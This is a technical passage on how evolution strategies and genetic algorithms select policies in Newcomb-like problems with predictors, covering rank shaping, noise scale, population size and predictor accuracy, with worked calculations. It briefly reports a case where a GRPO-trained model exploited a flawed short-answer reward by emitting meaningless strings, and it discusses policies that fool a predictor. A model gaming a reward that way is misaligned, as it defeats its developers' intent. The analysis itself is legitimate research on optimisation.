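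In the running example with θ = 0, σ = 0.5 and ε = ±1, the candidates are at 0.5 and −0.5 and one-box with probabilities of 0.622 and 0.378. If the predictor responds to each candidate, their expected returns are 8.112 and 6.888. Since 2σ = 1, the estimate is the difference between the returns, which is +1.225 when computed from the unrounded returns. The true slope of F is +1.25. The estimate is slightly lower because the logistic curve flattens away from θ = 0. Averaged over all Gaussian ε, the estimate is about +1.18, which is the slope of S. With a learning rate of 0.5, this pair moves the centre to θ = 0.61 and raises p from 0.5 to 0.65. If each candidate plays only once, however, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 7.7.

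If the predictor reads the centre, the box is full half the time for both candidates, and their returns swap. The estimate is −1.225, and an update with the same learning rate lowers p to 0.35.

Mirrored pairs require two evaluations per direction. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) evaluate each perturbation once and subtract the average return of the other candidates, called a leave-one-out baseline. In tests on parts of a language model, this roughly halved the squared error of the update for the same number of evaluations, because the search could try twice as many directions. Pairing still helps when conditions vary, since Kaya and Hashemi note that evaluating both members on the same questions cancels the difficulty of those questions. In a predictor environment, starting both members from the same predictor state similarly cancels any drift in the predictor.

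### Rank shaping

Rank shaping replaces the returns in a generation with their ranks before computing the update. One version spaces the ranks evenly from −0.5 for the worst candidate to +0.5 for the best. Salimans and colleagues found that rank shaping removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training.

In a predictor environment, rank shaping can also reverse the result, because it discards the size of the payoffs. Suppose the payoffs are the original $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the predictor gives weight 0.3 to the candidate's own policy and 0.7 to the population average. A search that uses raw returns then moves towards one-boxing, because the weight on the candidate's own policy is above the raw-return threshold of 0.001.

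Now let each candidate play once and rank the results. Compare two candidates, A and B, where A one-boxes more often than B by a small amount Δ:

- A's box is full more often by 0.3Δ, and a candidate with a full box always outranks one with an empty box.
- If both boxes are full or both are empty, a candidate that takes both boxes outranks one that takes only the opaque box, and B takes both boxes more often by Δ.

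When boxes are full half the time, the two boxes match half the time. A's wins minus its losses are therefore 0.3Δ − 0.5Δ, which is negative. The search moves towards two-boxing because ranking gives an advantage of $1,000 as much weight as an advantage of $1,000,000.

If the box is full with probability c, two boxes match (both full or both empty) with probability c² + (1 − c)², and one-boxing gains only if the weight w exceeds this threshold. The threshold is ½ at c = 0.5 and 0.82 at c = 0.9, regardless of the payoffs. A predictor that reads each candidate accurately has w = 1, which exceeds the threshold at every p strictly between 0 and 1. With a weaker predictor, the problem can be fixed by averaging each candidate's return over enough plays that the ranks follow the expected returns.

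The same calculation applies to a search that keeps only the sign of the difference within each mirrored pair. Z-scoring subtracts the generation's mean return and divides by its standard deviation. This preserves the relative sizes of the returns, so in a large population it doesn't change the threshold.

### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm has no centre and computes no gradient. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, use a deliberately simple version:

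1. Evaluate all N candidates in the generation.
2. Keep the T candidates with the highest returns as parents. This is truncation selection.
3. Create N − 1 new candidates. For each one, pick a parent at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its parameters. This is mutation.
4. Copy the best candidate of the old generation unchanged into the new one. This candidate is the elite.

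Many genetic algorithms also combine the parameters of two parents, but Such and colleagues left this out. Because a candidate can score well once by luck, they tested the ten best candidates on 30 further episodes each and chose the one with the highest average score as the elite.

A candidate's expected number of offspring depends on how likely its return is to fall among the top T. The algorithm therefore selects for a high chance of an outstanding return, which can favor a different policy than selecting for a high average return. In the running example, the highest possible return is 15, which requires a full box and a candidate that takes both boxes. If the predictor makes a separate draw from the candidate's policy, the candidate gets 15 with probability p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½.

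Suppose the first generation covers all values of p evenly, each candidate plays once, and the algorithm keeps the best tenth. About a sixth earn 15, so every parent comes from that group, and the parents' average p is ½. Later generations cluster around p = ½, where the expected return is 7.5, instead of reaching an expected return of 10. The extra episodes improve the choice of elite, since an average of 30 plays has a standard error of about 1, but they don't affect the choice of the other parents. To select one-boxers reliably, the algorithm has to average several plays for every candidate before ranking them.

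### Perturbing parameters and sampling actions

A policy-gradient method learns from variation that it creates by sampling an action at every step. A whole-policy search changes the parameters once, before the evaluation starts, and keeps them fixed until it ends. Salimans and colleagues estimate that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimator grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode, while the variance of an evolution strategy's estimator does not depend on episode length.

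The source of the variation also determines what the predictor has to predict. Suppose the candidates' parameters are centred on 0, and each candidate is deterministic and one-boxes if its parameter is above 0. Half the candidates one-box and earn 10, and half two-box and earn 5. The average is 7.5, the same as for a single policy that one-boxes half the time. But under that single policy, two-boxing returns 5 more on average than one-boxing, while across the deterministic candidates it returns 5 less.

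Deterministic candidates also remove the noise from this example. One play gives the exact return, so the genetic algorithm no longer favours policies near p = ½. However, a deterministic candidate can't represent a mixed policy, even when a mixed policy is best. In Death in Damascus, an even mixture earns 5 on average, but a deterministic candidate always picks the same city, and a predictor that reads the candidate predicts that city every time. Every deterministic candidate therefore earns 0, and the search has no basis for selecting between them.

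The failure is harder to notice if the predictor reads only the population average. With half the candidates in each city, each candidate escapes half the time and earns 5 on average, which looks like the best possible result. But the variation is between candidates, and each one always chooses the same city. When the developer deploys one of them and the predictor reads that policy, the return falls to 0.

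The solution is to let the policy output probabilities and sample its actions from them, so that the search can adjust the mixture directly. Sarkar and colleagues report a related effect in a language model. They scored candidates by pass@4, which counts a question as solved if any of four sampled answers is correct, so the score depended on the spread of the model's answers as well as their quality. The number of distinct answers per question rose during training. When they scored single answers instead, the model collapsed towards one final answer per question.

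### From natural evolution strategies to language models

Rechenberg and Schwefel developed evolution strategies in the 1970s. *Natural Evolution Strategies* treats them as gradient ascent on the expected score of a search distribution, which can be Gaussian or have heavier tails. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) follows the natural gradient, which corrects the ordinary gradient for how strongly each parameter changes the distribution. It computes this correction exactly and combines it with baselines and fitness shaping, which covers transformations such as rank shaping.

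Salimans and colleagues simplified the method by keeping σ fixed, and synchronized the random seeds so that up to 1,440 parallel workers had to exchange only returns. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. On Atari games, one-hour runs scored higher than the published results of A3C, a policy-gradient method, on 23 games and lower on 28.

Petroski Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve networks with more than four million parameters, testing about 1,000 candidates per generation. The genetic algorithm beat an evolution strategy on 6 of 13 Atari games. Random search also beat the evolution strategy on 3 of the 13, so part of the genetic algorithm's success may come from trying many different policies.

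Researchers generally doubted that whole-policy search could work on the billions of parameters in a language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made it work with only 30 candidates per generation. They fine-tuned seven models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled answer with others to the same question. Their evolution strategy used neither mirrored pairs nor rank shaping. The candidates were deterministic because they always chose the most probable next token.

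EGGROLL, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, makes much larger populations practical by building the perturbation for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, often single columns, instead of drawing every entry separately. On a set of mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average as a published reinforcement-learning run. Evolution strategies thus compete with policy gradients on such tasks, but they do not have the large lead on every task that they have on Countdown.

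The settings vary widely between tasks:

| Task and source | Model | σ | Candidates | Reward processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 0.001 | 30 | Z-score within each generation |
| Countdown, Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 0.0007 | 256 | Subtract the mean for each question, divide by one shared standard deviation |
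| School mathematics, Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 7 billion | 0.002 | 8,192 parallel answers, 512 per question | As for their Countdown run |
| Trading, Sarkar and colleagues | Order-book model, 360 million | 0.01 | 65,536 parallel runs | Ranks spread from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Pretraining from scratch, Sarkar and colleagues | Small model with 8-bit integer weights | 1/16 | 2 to 1,048,576 | Sign of the difference within each mirrored pair |

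Kaya and Hashemi also used σ = 0.001 in their reward-based runs, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Raising it to 0.004 cut the mean reward by 70 to 100% in their smaller models. Given equal running time, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.0% on school mathematics with their leave-one-out version and 65.9% with mirrored pairs. The leave-one-out version gained by fitting more updates into that time, and the difference was small when both methods used the same number of evaluations.

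A proof shows that EGGROLL's average update need not be the gradient of any function, because its perturbations are not fully Gaussian. In one constructed example, the update pushes the centre away from a maximum. But the update is exact wherever the return is quadratic, and it stayed closely aligned with the ordinary gradient in tests on small blocks of a language model.

None of these tasks includes a predictor, so the results show that the search is practical at this scale but not which disposition it would select. Anyone who adds a predictor has to check how the code stores the candidates. Qiu and colleagues add each candidate's perturbation to the model's weights, run the evaluation and then subtract the perturbation. A predictor that queries that copy of the model during the evaluation therefore reads the candidate. EGGROLL keeps one set of base weights for all candidates and adds each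 candidate's correction during the computation. A predictor that queries the base weights without the correction reads the centre, which is the case that gave −1.225 in the worked example.

### Matching the method to the predictor

Finite differences suit a policy with few adjustable parameters and a predictor that responds smoothly. If a single parameter sets the probability of one-boxing, the experimenter can divide all the plays between two policies and estimate the slope from the difference in their average payoffs. This simplicity also makes the method a good check on a more complicated search.

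Evolution strategies suit large networks because each update combines information from every candidate and can tolerate noise in individual returns. They can also move a policy past a threshold when the candidates fall on both sides of it. Qiu and colleagues argue that averaging over nearby candidates makes a flawed reward harder to exploit, because a loophole that works only at one exact setting of the parameters adds little to the average. In their test, which rewarded short answers, some GRPO runs produced short strings of meaningless symbols, but the evolution strategy did not. By the same reasoning, averaging would discourage policies that fool the predictor only within a narrow range of parameters, but not those that fool it over a wide range.

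An evolution strategy returns the centre of its search distribution, but the basic algorithm evaluates only the candidates sampled around that centre. A predictor that reads each candidate may therefore never have responded to the policy that the developer deploys. The developer has to evaluate the centre separately, with a predictor that reads it.

A genetic algorithm returns a policy that the search has evaluated, so the predictor has already responded to that policy. It is also the best choice when the slope near the starting point leads the wrong way. With the predictor that takes the majority of three samples, a search that follows the slope from below p = 0.09 ends at two-boxing. A genetic algorithm whose first generation covers a wide range of p can immediately select parents near the best policy, at about p = 0.91. Such and colleagues saw similar jumps on two Atari games, where the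 first generation already beat the final score of DQN, a value-based learner. But selection acts on each candidate's own return, so every candidate needs enough plays to make that return reliable. To save evaluations, the experimenter can use a genetic algorithm to find a promising region and then run an evolution strategy from the best policy it found.

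## Setting the noise scale and the population size

The threshold predictor fills the opaque box only if the candidate's one-boxing probability p exceeds ½. The noise scale σ and the population size affect how often an evolution strategy's candidates exceed that threshold.

The payoffs are the original ones in thousands of dollars, so a full box is worth 1000 and the transparent box 1. Let θ be the log-odds of one-boxing. Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) as before, and the threshold is at θ = 0. A candidate's average payoff over its own random choices is 1001 − p above the threshold and 1 − p at or below it. The figures for this predictor are calculated directly from these definitions and are not published results. They assume that the prediction and the return are free of errors. The next section allows for errors in both.

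### The smoothed slope

Write μ for the centre, so that a candidate lies at μ + σε with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution. The candidate finds a full box if ε exceeds −μ/σ, which happens with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The average return of the cloud of candidates is therefore

S(μ) = 1000Φ(μ/σ) + 1 − E[p].

Its slope is

dS/dμ = 1000φ(μ/σ)/σ − E[p(1 − p)],

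where φ is the standard normal density and E averages over the candidates. The term with φ is the gain from moving more candidates across the threshold. The average of p(1 − p) is the loss from taking the transparent box less often.

Suppose the search starts at μ = −3, where the centre one-boxes with probability 0.047.

| σ | Gain from crossings | Loss on the transparent box | Slope at μ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
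| 0.1 | 0 (to any practical precision) | 0.045 | −0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.049 | −0.049 |
| 0.7 | 0.059 | 0.053 | +0.006 |
| 1 | 4.43 | 0.060 | +4.37 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 0.078 | +64.7 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 0.079 | +80.6 |

The loss hardly changes with σ, but the gain changes enormously because it depends on the tail of a normal distribution. The slope changes sign just below σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.5, the million dollars contribute only about one cent per unit of θ, so the search moves towards two-boxing. The gain peaks when σ equals the distance to the threshold, which is 3 here. With a larger σ, moving the centre has less effect on the share of candidates that cross the threshold.

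### Expected steps and typical steps

The slope is an average over all the populations the search could draw, but a real search draws only one per generation. Salimans and colleagues wrote that the method works only if perturbations occasionally lead to better returns. With a threshold predictor, this means that a candidate must occasionally cross the threshold.

| σ | One candidate crosses | At least one of 100 crosses | At least one of 1,000 crosses | Population for a 95% chance of a crossing |
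|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 3 billion |
| 0.7 | 0.0009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 330,000 |
| 1 | 0.135% | 13% | 74% | 2,200 |
| 2 | 6.7% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | 44 |

At σ = 1, a population of 100 contains no crossing in 87% of generations. If the search subtracts the mean return, the estimated slope in those generations averages about −0.06, and the centre moves slightly towards two-boxing. In the other 13%, the estimate averages about +35. The average over all generations is the +4.37 in the first table, but hardly any single generation produces an estimate close to that. Raising the population to 1,000 leaves the expected slope at +4.37 but spreads the gain over more generations.

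At σ = 1 the downward drift does little harm, because a crossing occurs about every eight generations. At σ = 0.7 the drift can decide the outcome, because a population of 100 contains a crossing only about once in 1,100 generations. With a learning rate of 0.01, the centre falls by about 0.0005 per generation until a crossing occurs. After 300 generations it has fallen by 0.15, which cuts the chance of a crossing by almost two thirds. Only about a quarter of such runs would ever produce a full box, even though the expected slope at the start favours one-boxing.

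Z-scoring makes rare crossings count for less. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) describes z-scoring and rank shaping as ways to control the size of updates. But z-scoring divides by a standard deviation that varies between generations. In a generation without a crossing, the returns differ by only a few hundredths, and z-scoring scales these differences up to a step of about −0.87 times the learning rate. In a generation of 100 with one crossing, the million dollars raises the standard deviation so much that the step is only about +0.33 times the learning rate. At σ = 1, the expected step is therefore −0.72 times the learning rate with 100 candidates and −0.13 times with 1,000. It becomes positive only above about 1,500 candidates, although raw returns favour one-boxing at any population size.

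This matters because the language-model runs that succeeded with 30 candidates used z-scores. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) explain why so few were enough. They split each perturbation into a part along the gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. Averaging over N candidates keeps the expected progress along the gradient and shrinks the sideways part in proportion to 1/√N. Once the sideways part is too small to lower the return noticeably through curvature, extra candidates add almost nothing. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on small Sudoku puzzles, the gain per update levelled off at about 30 candidates.

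In the same runs, every candidate often scored worse than the centre while the centre kept improving. The search could still infer better directions from the differences between the candidates' scores, so it did not need a candidate that beat the centre. But this explanation assumes that the return consists of a slope, smooth curvature and some fine-grained irregularity. If no candidate crosses a threshold, the differences between their scores don't reflect it. With 30 candidates and σ = 1, at least one candidate crosses a threshold three standard deviations away in only 4% of generations. A population size that suits an ordinary task can therefore be far too small for a threshold predictor.

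### Rank shaping with exact returns

With rank shaping, a larger population does not help. Suppose rank shaping scores each candidate by the share of the others it beats, and let t = −μ/σ be the distance from the centre up to the threshold in units of σ.

Below the threshold, a lower p gives a higher return, so a candidate beats only those between itself and the threshold. Their share is Φ(t) − Φ(ε). A candidate above the threshold beats everyone below it, and also everyone further above the threshold than itself. This share is 1 + Φ(t) − Φ(ε). The expected step is proportional to the average of this share times ε. Three facts give the result:

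- the constant Φ(t) contributes nothing, because ε averages to zero;
- the extra 1 for candidates above the threshold contributes φ(t);
- the average of Φ(ε) times ε is 1/(2√π), about 0.282.

The expected step is therefore proportional to

φ(t) − 1/(2√π).

When the centre is below the threshold, this is positive only if t is less than √(ln 2), or about 0.83. The prize does not appear in the formula, so whatever its size, the centre must be within 0.83σ of the threshold before the search turns towards one-boxing. From μ = −3, this requires a σ above 3.6, compared with about 0.7 for raw returns.

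In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) prove that rank-based updates approach a definite limit as the population grows, but they don't show how large the population must be for the limit to be a good approximation. With evenly spaced ranks, we don't need to know that here. A rank counts pairwise wins, and the expected result of each comparison is the same in any population, so the expected step has the same sign with 10 candidates as with 10 million.

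Other ways of weighting the ranks work from further below the threshold. Suppose the search gives equal weight to the best fraction q of the candidates and ignores the rest. When its mean is below the threshold, it selects every candidate that crossed and fills the remaining places with the most committed two-boxers. The two groups pull in opposite directions, so the step points towards one-boxing only if candidates that crossed fill more than half the places. With q = 5%, more than 2.5% of the candidates must cross, so the mean must be less than 1.96σ below the threshold. With q = 20%, the limit is 1.28σ. *Natural Evolution Strategies* reports that the choice of weights has not been crucial to performance, as long as they depend on rank and increase with it. With a threshold predictor, however, the choice can determine whether the search moves towards one-boxing or two-boxing.

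Ollivier and colleagues also prove that this kind of selection steadily improves a quantile of the returns. With q = 5%, the search improves the return that the top 5% exceed. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2012) extends a result of this type to finite populations, with a probability that approaches 1 as the population grows. The number of candidates needed may depend on the function and on the current position of the search. The search can satisfy this guarantee and still lose the prize. At μ = −3 and σ = 1, the threshold for the top 5% is a return of about 0.99, or $990, because far fewer than 5% of candidates have a full box. The search can raise this threshold towards $1,000 by two-boxing more reliably, while full boxes become rarer.

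Deterministic candidates avoid the problem. If each candidate one-boxes when θ is above 0 and two-boxes otherwise, every candidate below the threshold earns exactly 1 and every candidate above it earns 1000. Ollivier and colleagues give tied candidates the average weight over all their possible orderings. The expected step is then proportional to φ(t)/2, which is positive at every distance from the threshold. The step is still tiny when the threshold is far away, but selection no longer pushes the search towards two-boxing before a candidate crosses it.

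### Where the search settles

The pull towards two-boxing remains after the centre crosses the threshold. Among policies with a full box, those that take the transparent box more often earn more. The return rises towards 1000.5 as p falls towards ½, but at exactly ½ the box is empty. No policy is optimal, because for every p above ½ a slightly smaller p earns more. Bell and colleagues mention that an optimal policy may not exist when the environment responds discontinuously to the policy.

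The spread of the candidates keeps the centre from moving right up to the threshold, because some of them would then fall below it and lose the prize. With evenly spaced ranks, the expected step is zero when the centre is 0.83σ above the threshold. With raw returns, it is zero where 1000φ(μ/σ)/σ equals the average of p(1 − p). A search that gives equal weight to the best 5% settles only 0.06σ above the threshold.

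| σ | p at rest, best 5% | p at rest, evenly spaced ranks | p at rest, raw returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The search thus selects just enough one-boxing for the predictor to fill the opaque box, plus a margin set by the noise. At σ = 0.5, a rank-based search ends with a policy that takes both boxes 40% of the time and always finds the opaque box full. Its return of $1,000,400 is only $400 more than a committed one-boxer would earn, so someone who saw only the return might mistake it for one.

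The size of the margin depends on how much each rule penalises an empty box. With raw returns, an empty box counts as a loss of a million dollars, so at σ = 0.5 the centre rests where only about one candidate in 90,000 falls below the threshold. With a population of 100, such a candidate appears about once in 900 generations, so in practice the centre drifts down until one appears and then jumps back up. With evenly spaced ranks, an empty box counts only as a low place in the order, and about 20% of the candidates have one at the resting point. Selecting the best 5% ignores all other candidates, and almost half the candidates have an empty box at its resting point.

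The margin also depends on σ staying fixed. Some natural evolution strategies adjust σ by following the slope of the average return with respect to σ. At the raw-return resting point for σ = 0.5, this slope is about −0.4, so the search would narrow its cloud, move closer to the threshold and lose most of its margin. Before the search reaches that point, adjusting σ can help or harm. From μ = −3, it would widen a cloud that started at σ = 0.7 and narrow one that started at σ = 0.5. Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ in their tasks.

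### Robustness to perturbation

The margin is an example of a more general effect. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that an evolution strategy favors parameters that still perform well after random perturbation, because it optimizes the average return of its candidates. With a fixed σ, it cannot settle where good performance requires more precise parameters than the spread of its candidates allows.

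They demonstrated this on artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, a flat gap with zero reward separated the starting region from a better one. The evolution strategy crossed the gap at σ = 0.18, but it failed to cross at lower values of σ, as did ordinary finite differences. When they removed the better region, the same search stayed where it was, so it had crossed because some candidates had sampled the far side. A search that starts below a predictor's threshold faces a similar gap, except that reward also falls as the search approaches the threshold.

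Large noise worked badly on other landscapes. Where reward rose along a narrowing path, the search stopped early at σ = 0.12. Another landscape had a ring of high reward around a small hole with no reward. At σ = 0.16 the centre settled in the middle of the hole, because most candidates fell on the ring. The same could happen with a predictor that left the box empty for a small pocket of policies. If the centre settled in that pocket, the candidates' returns would be high, but the deployed policy would get an empty box.

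Lehman and colleagues then tested the idea on a simulated humanoid robot whose network had about 167,000 weights. They trained ten controllers with each of three methods, an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and the policy-gradient method TRPO, all to roughly the same score. They perturbed each controller 1,000 times and divided its median score after perturbation by its original score. At the evolution strategy's training noise of 0.02, its controllers kept significantly more of their performance than the others. The genetic algorithm's controllers were less robust even under the much smaller perturbations of 0.00224 used in their training, so random perturbation alone doesn't produce robustness. TRPO doesn't perturb parameters, but its controllers were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's.

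Later theory supports the effect for smooth problems. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that, for a small perturbation size λ, the smoothed loss approximately equals the original loss plus λ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all parameter directions. Among equally good solutions, the search therefore favors flat ones, and more strongly as λ grows. For convex and sufficiently smooth losses, they prove that the search converges to approximately the flattest minimum. Curvature also fell in their tests on simple classifiers and on RoBERTa, a language model. The proof does not cover losses with a jump, but the mechanism is the same, because the average over the cloud includes candidates with higher losses.

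*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that this does not distinguish evolution strategies from finite differences, because the two methods converge as the number of parameters grows, so finite differences would work equally well at the same σ. It also points out that a whole perturbation is much larger than σ, because every parameter contributes to its length. The disagreement is largely about definitions, because Lehman and colleagues define finite differences by their tiny steps. With equally large steps, random-direction finite differences would leave a similar margin above the threshold.

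Evidence from language models is mixed. Dailey and colleagues perturbed saved models from their runs 300 times at each of several noise scales. Perturbing the original model changed its average score little. After 100 updates the same perturbations clearly lowered the score, and after 500 updates of Sudoku training, models perturbed at the training σ of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the centre. This shows that the centre's score can depend on fairly precise parameter values even after a search with fixed noise. It doesn't refute the preference for robust solutions, because the original model had less skill to lose and the study didn't include a gradient-trained model of equal score for comparison.

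Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy rose gradually over a long distance along the evolution strategy's total change from the original model, whereas along GRPO's change it rose quickly and then fell soon after the trained point. Hoy and colleagues attribute the flatness of the evolution strategy's curve mainly to random drift, so it isn't strong evidence of robustness. Most of the evolution strategy's change lay in directions that hardly affected the task. None of these studies measured how far a selected disposition lay from the point where a predictor would change its forecast. The margins in the table are predictions that nobody appears to have tested on a large model.

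### Choosing σ and the population size for a network

In a large network, σ applies to individual weights, but the crossing probability depends on the resulting spread in the log-odds of one-boxing. If the log-odds change roughly linearly over the range of the perturbations, this spread equals σ times the length of the gradient of the log-odds. A σ of 0.001 could produce a spread of 0.01 in one model and 1 in another. An experimenter can measure the spread without running the predictor by drawing 100 candidates, recording each one's probability of one-boxing and taking the standard deviation of the log-odds. The distance to the suspected threshold divided by this spread then replaces |μ|/σ in the tables above.

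*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) applied 1,000 random perturbations to each of several Qwen2.5 models and found many that improved performance on reasoning tasks, with more of them per sample in larger models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) ran a similar search with 300 perturbations at several noise scales, kept the 20 best and tested them on new questions. It found improved models in 12 of 18 cases on school mathematics, but none for the three behaviours that occupied the narrowest regions of parameter space. A disposition to one-box could belong to either group, so success on mathematics is not evidence that random perturbations will find it.

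Large perturbations damage the model's other skills, which limits how far σ can rise. Dailey and colleagues found that progress on Sudoku also deteriorated above a certain σ, as the differences between candidates stopped reflecting the local slope. If the threshold is out of reach at the largest σ the model tolerates, starting closer usually takes less compute than adding candidates. With σ = 0.5, a search starting at μ = −3 needs a population of 3 billion to make a crossing likely. From μ = −1, where the policy one-boxes 27% of the time, 100 candidates include a crossing in 90% of generations. The experimenter could bring the policy there with a different prompt or some preliminary training. This start is close enough with raw returns, but with evenly spaced ranks the search would move away from the threshold, which is still 2σ away.

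Population size also affects behaviour that the search does not score. Hoy and colleagues show that the squared length of the random drift is about α²dT/N after T updates, where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters and N the population size. For their first task, with 4 billion parameters, 100 updates, 30 candidates and a learning rate of 0.00075, the formula gives a length of about 87. They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO. After training on four tasks in sequence, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had fallen by 3.7 percentage points with the evolution strategy and risen by 0.8 with GRPO.

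Quadrupling the population halves the length of the drift. Hoy and colleagues kept the learning rate at half the noise scale σ, a common rule in language-model runs, so doubling σ to reach a threshold would also double the drift. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping the learning rate fixed when increasing σ.

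## Allowing for predictors that make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the threshold predictor makes no errors, but real predictors misjudge some policies. The predictor accuracy that a search needs depends on how the search uses returns to choose new parameters.

Suppose the population consists of one-boxers, which always take only the opaque box, and two-boxers, which always take both. The predictor identifies a candidate's type correctly with probability q and makes a fresh judgement in each trial. In thousands of dollars, the opaque box is still worth 1000 when full, and the transparent box is worth 1.

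| Return | Who gets it | Probability for a candidate of that type |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | A two-boxer whom the predictor misjudged | 1 − q |
| 1000 | A one-boxer whom the predictor judged correctly | q |
| 1 | A two-boxer whom the predictor judged correctly | q |
| 0 | A one-boxer whom the predictor misjudged | 1 − q |

### The accuracy that expected returns require

A one-boxer earns 1000q on average and a two-boxer earns 1000(1 − q) + 1, so one-boxing has the higher expected return when q exceeds 0.5005. If the full box is worth B and the transparent box T, q must exceed ½ + T/(2B). This is equivalent to the earlier condition that the weight w must exceed T/B, because one-boxers find a full box with probability q and two-boxers with probability 1 − q, which makes w equal to 2q − 1.

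With the running example's payoffs of 10 and 5, one-boxing has the higher expected return when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.75. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested value-based learners on a problem with the same payoffs after rescaling. An underwater robot chooses whether to repair an oil leak, where repairing corresponds to one-boxing. Over 10,000 rounds, the learners came to repair when accuracy was above about 0.75 and not to repair when it was below. Close to that value, SARSA chose more or less at random, while a learner that averaged its payoffs stayed closer to the expected-return rule. Value-based learners could one-box here because the prediction depended on the action itself.

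Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, derives a similar threshold for a risk-neutral agent, but his applies to the agent's confidence about who moves first. A search that uses raw returns is also risk-neutral, because its expected step depends only on average returns. Given enough trials, it favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, also find that evolution favours one-boxers when predictors can observe each player's type. But a search that uses ranks can favour two-boxers when the predictor is imperfect, even if one-boxers earn far more on average.

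### What one trial per candidate selects

Suppose each candidate plays once and the search applies rank shaping with evenly spaced ranks. A one-boxer outranks a two-boxer only if the predictor predicted both correctly, which happens with probability q². In every other case the two-boxer has the higher return. Rank shaping therefore favours one-boxing only if q² > ½, or q > 0.707 approximately. The proportion of one-boxers in the population doesn't matter, because comparisons within a type cancel out.

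At q = 0.7, for example, one-boxers earn 700 on average and two-boxers 301. But a one-boxer wins only 49% of its comparisons with two-boxers, so the search moves towards two-boxing.

Truncation selection can require much higher accuracy. Suppose the population has equal numbers of both types and the search keeps a fraction s as parents:

1. It first takes the misjudged two-boxers, who make up (1 − q)/2 of the population.
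2. It then takes the correctly judged one-boxers, who make up q/2. They outnumber the two-boxers among the parents once s exceeds 1 − q.
3. If s is above ½, it also has to take correctly judged two-boxers. One-boxers keep their majority only while s is below q.

Truncation selection thus favours one-boxing only if s lies between 1 − q and q. If the best 20% are kept, the predictor's accuracy must be above 0.8 for selection to favour one-boxing, and if the best 5% are kept, it must be above 0.95. The same limits determine whether the one-boxers' share rises when the population has unequal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers.

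At q = 0.75, one-boxers earn 750 on average and two-boxers 251. If a large population starts with equal numbers of each and the search keeps the best 20%, two-boxers make up 62.5% of the parents. If offspring inherit their parent's type, the two-boxers' share of the parents rises to 78% in the second generation, 98% in the third and 100% in the fourth.

The two types' returns have the same standard deviation but differently shaped distributions. One-boxers usually earn a lot and occasionally earn nothing, while two-boxers usually earn little and occasionally earn 1001, the highest return. A search that keeps only the best few candidates selects for that rare outcome. The size of the payoffs doesn't affect this, because such a search weights each candidate only by its position in the current distribution of returns, as *Beyond IGO-Flow* (2026) explains.

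Some evolution strategies use weights that favour the top ranks without a sharp cutoff. *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019) uses weights that fall with the logarithm of the rank over the upper half of the candidates and are constant over the lower half. In a large population with equal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers, these weights favour one-boxing only when the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.81.

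| Selection rule, one trial per candidate | Accuracy needed for one-boxing |
|---|---|
| Raw returns | 0.5005 |
| Keep the best half | 0.5 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 0.707 |
| Keep the best 20% | 0.8 |
| Logarithmic weights, lower half constant | 0.81 |
| Keep the best 10% | 0.9 |
| Keep the best 5% | 0.95 |

In biological models, too, the effect of noise depends on the selection rule. In one model in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), fluctuating payoffs are an advantage when fitness rises ever more steeply with payoff, and a disadvantage when the rise flattens out. In another, where individuals compare payoffs in pairs, the noise makes no difference. Policy search that keeps only the best few candidates resembles the case where fitness rises ever more steeply.

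The choice of elite in a genetic algorithm is especially vulnerable to the predictor's mistakes. Such and colleagues gave ten finalists extra episodes before choosing the elite, but they picked those finalists by their first scores. In a population of 1,000 with equal numbers of both types and q = 0.9, about 50 two-boxers earn 1001. All ten finalists are then two-boxers, so the elite will be a two-boxer despite the extra episodes. At q = 0.99, only about five two-boxers earn 1001. One-boxers fill the remaining places, and the extra episodes easily show that they are better.

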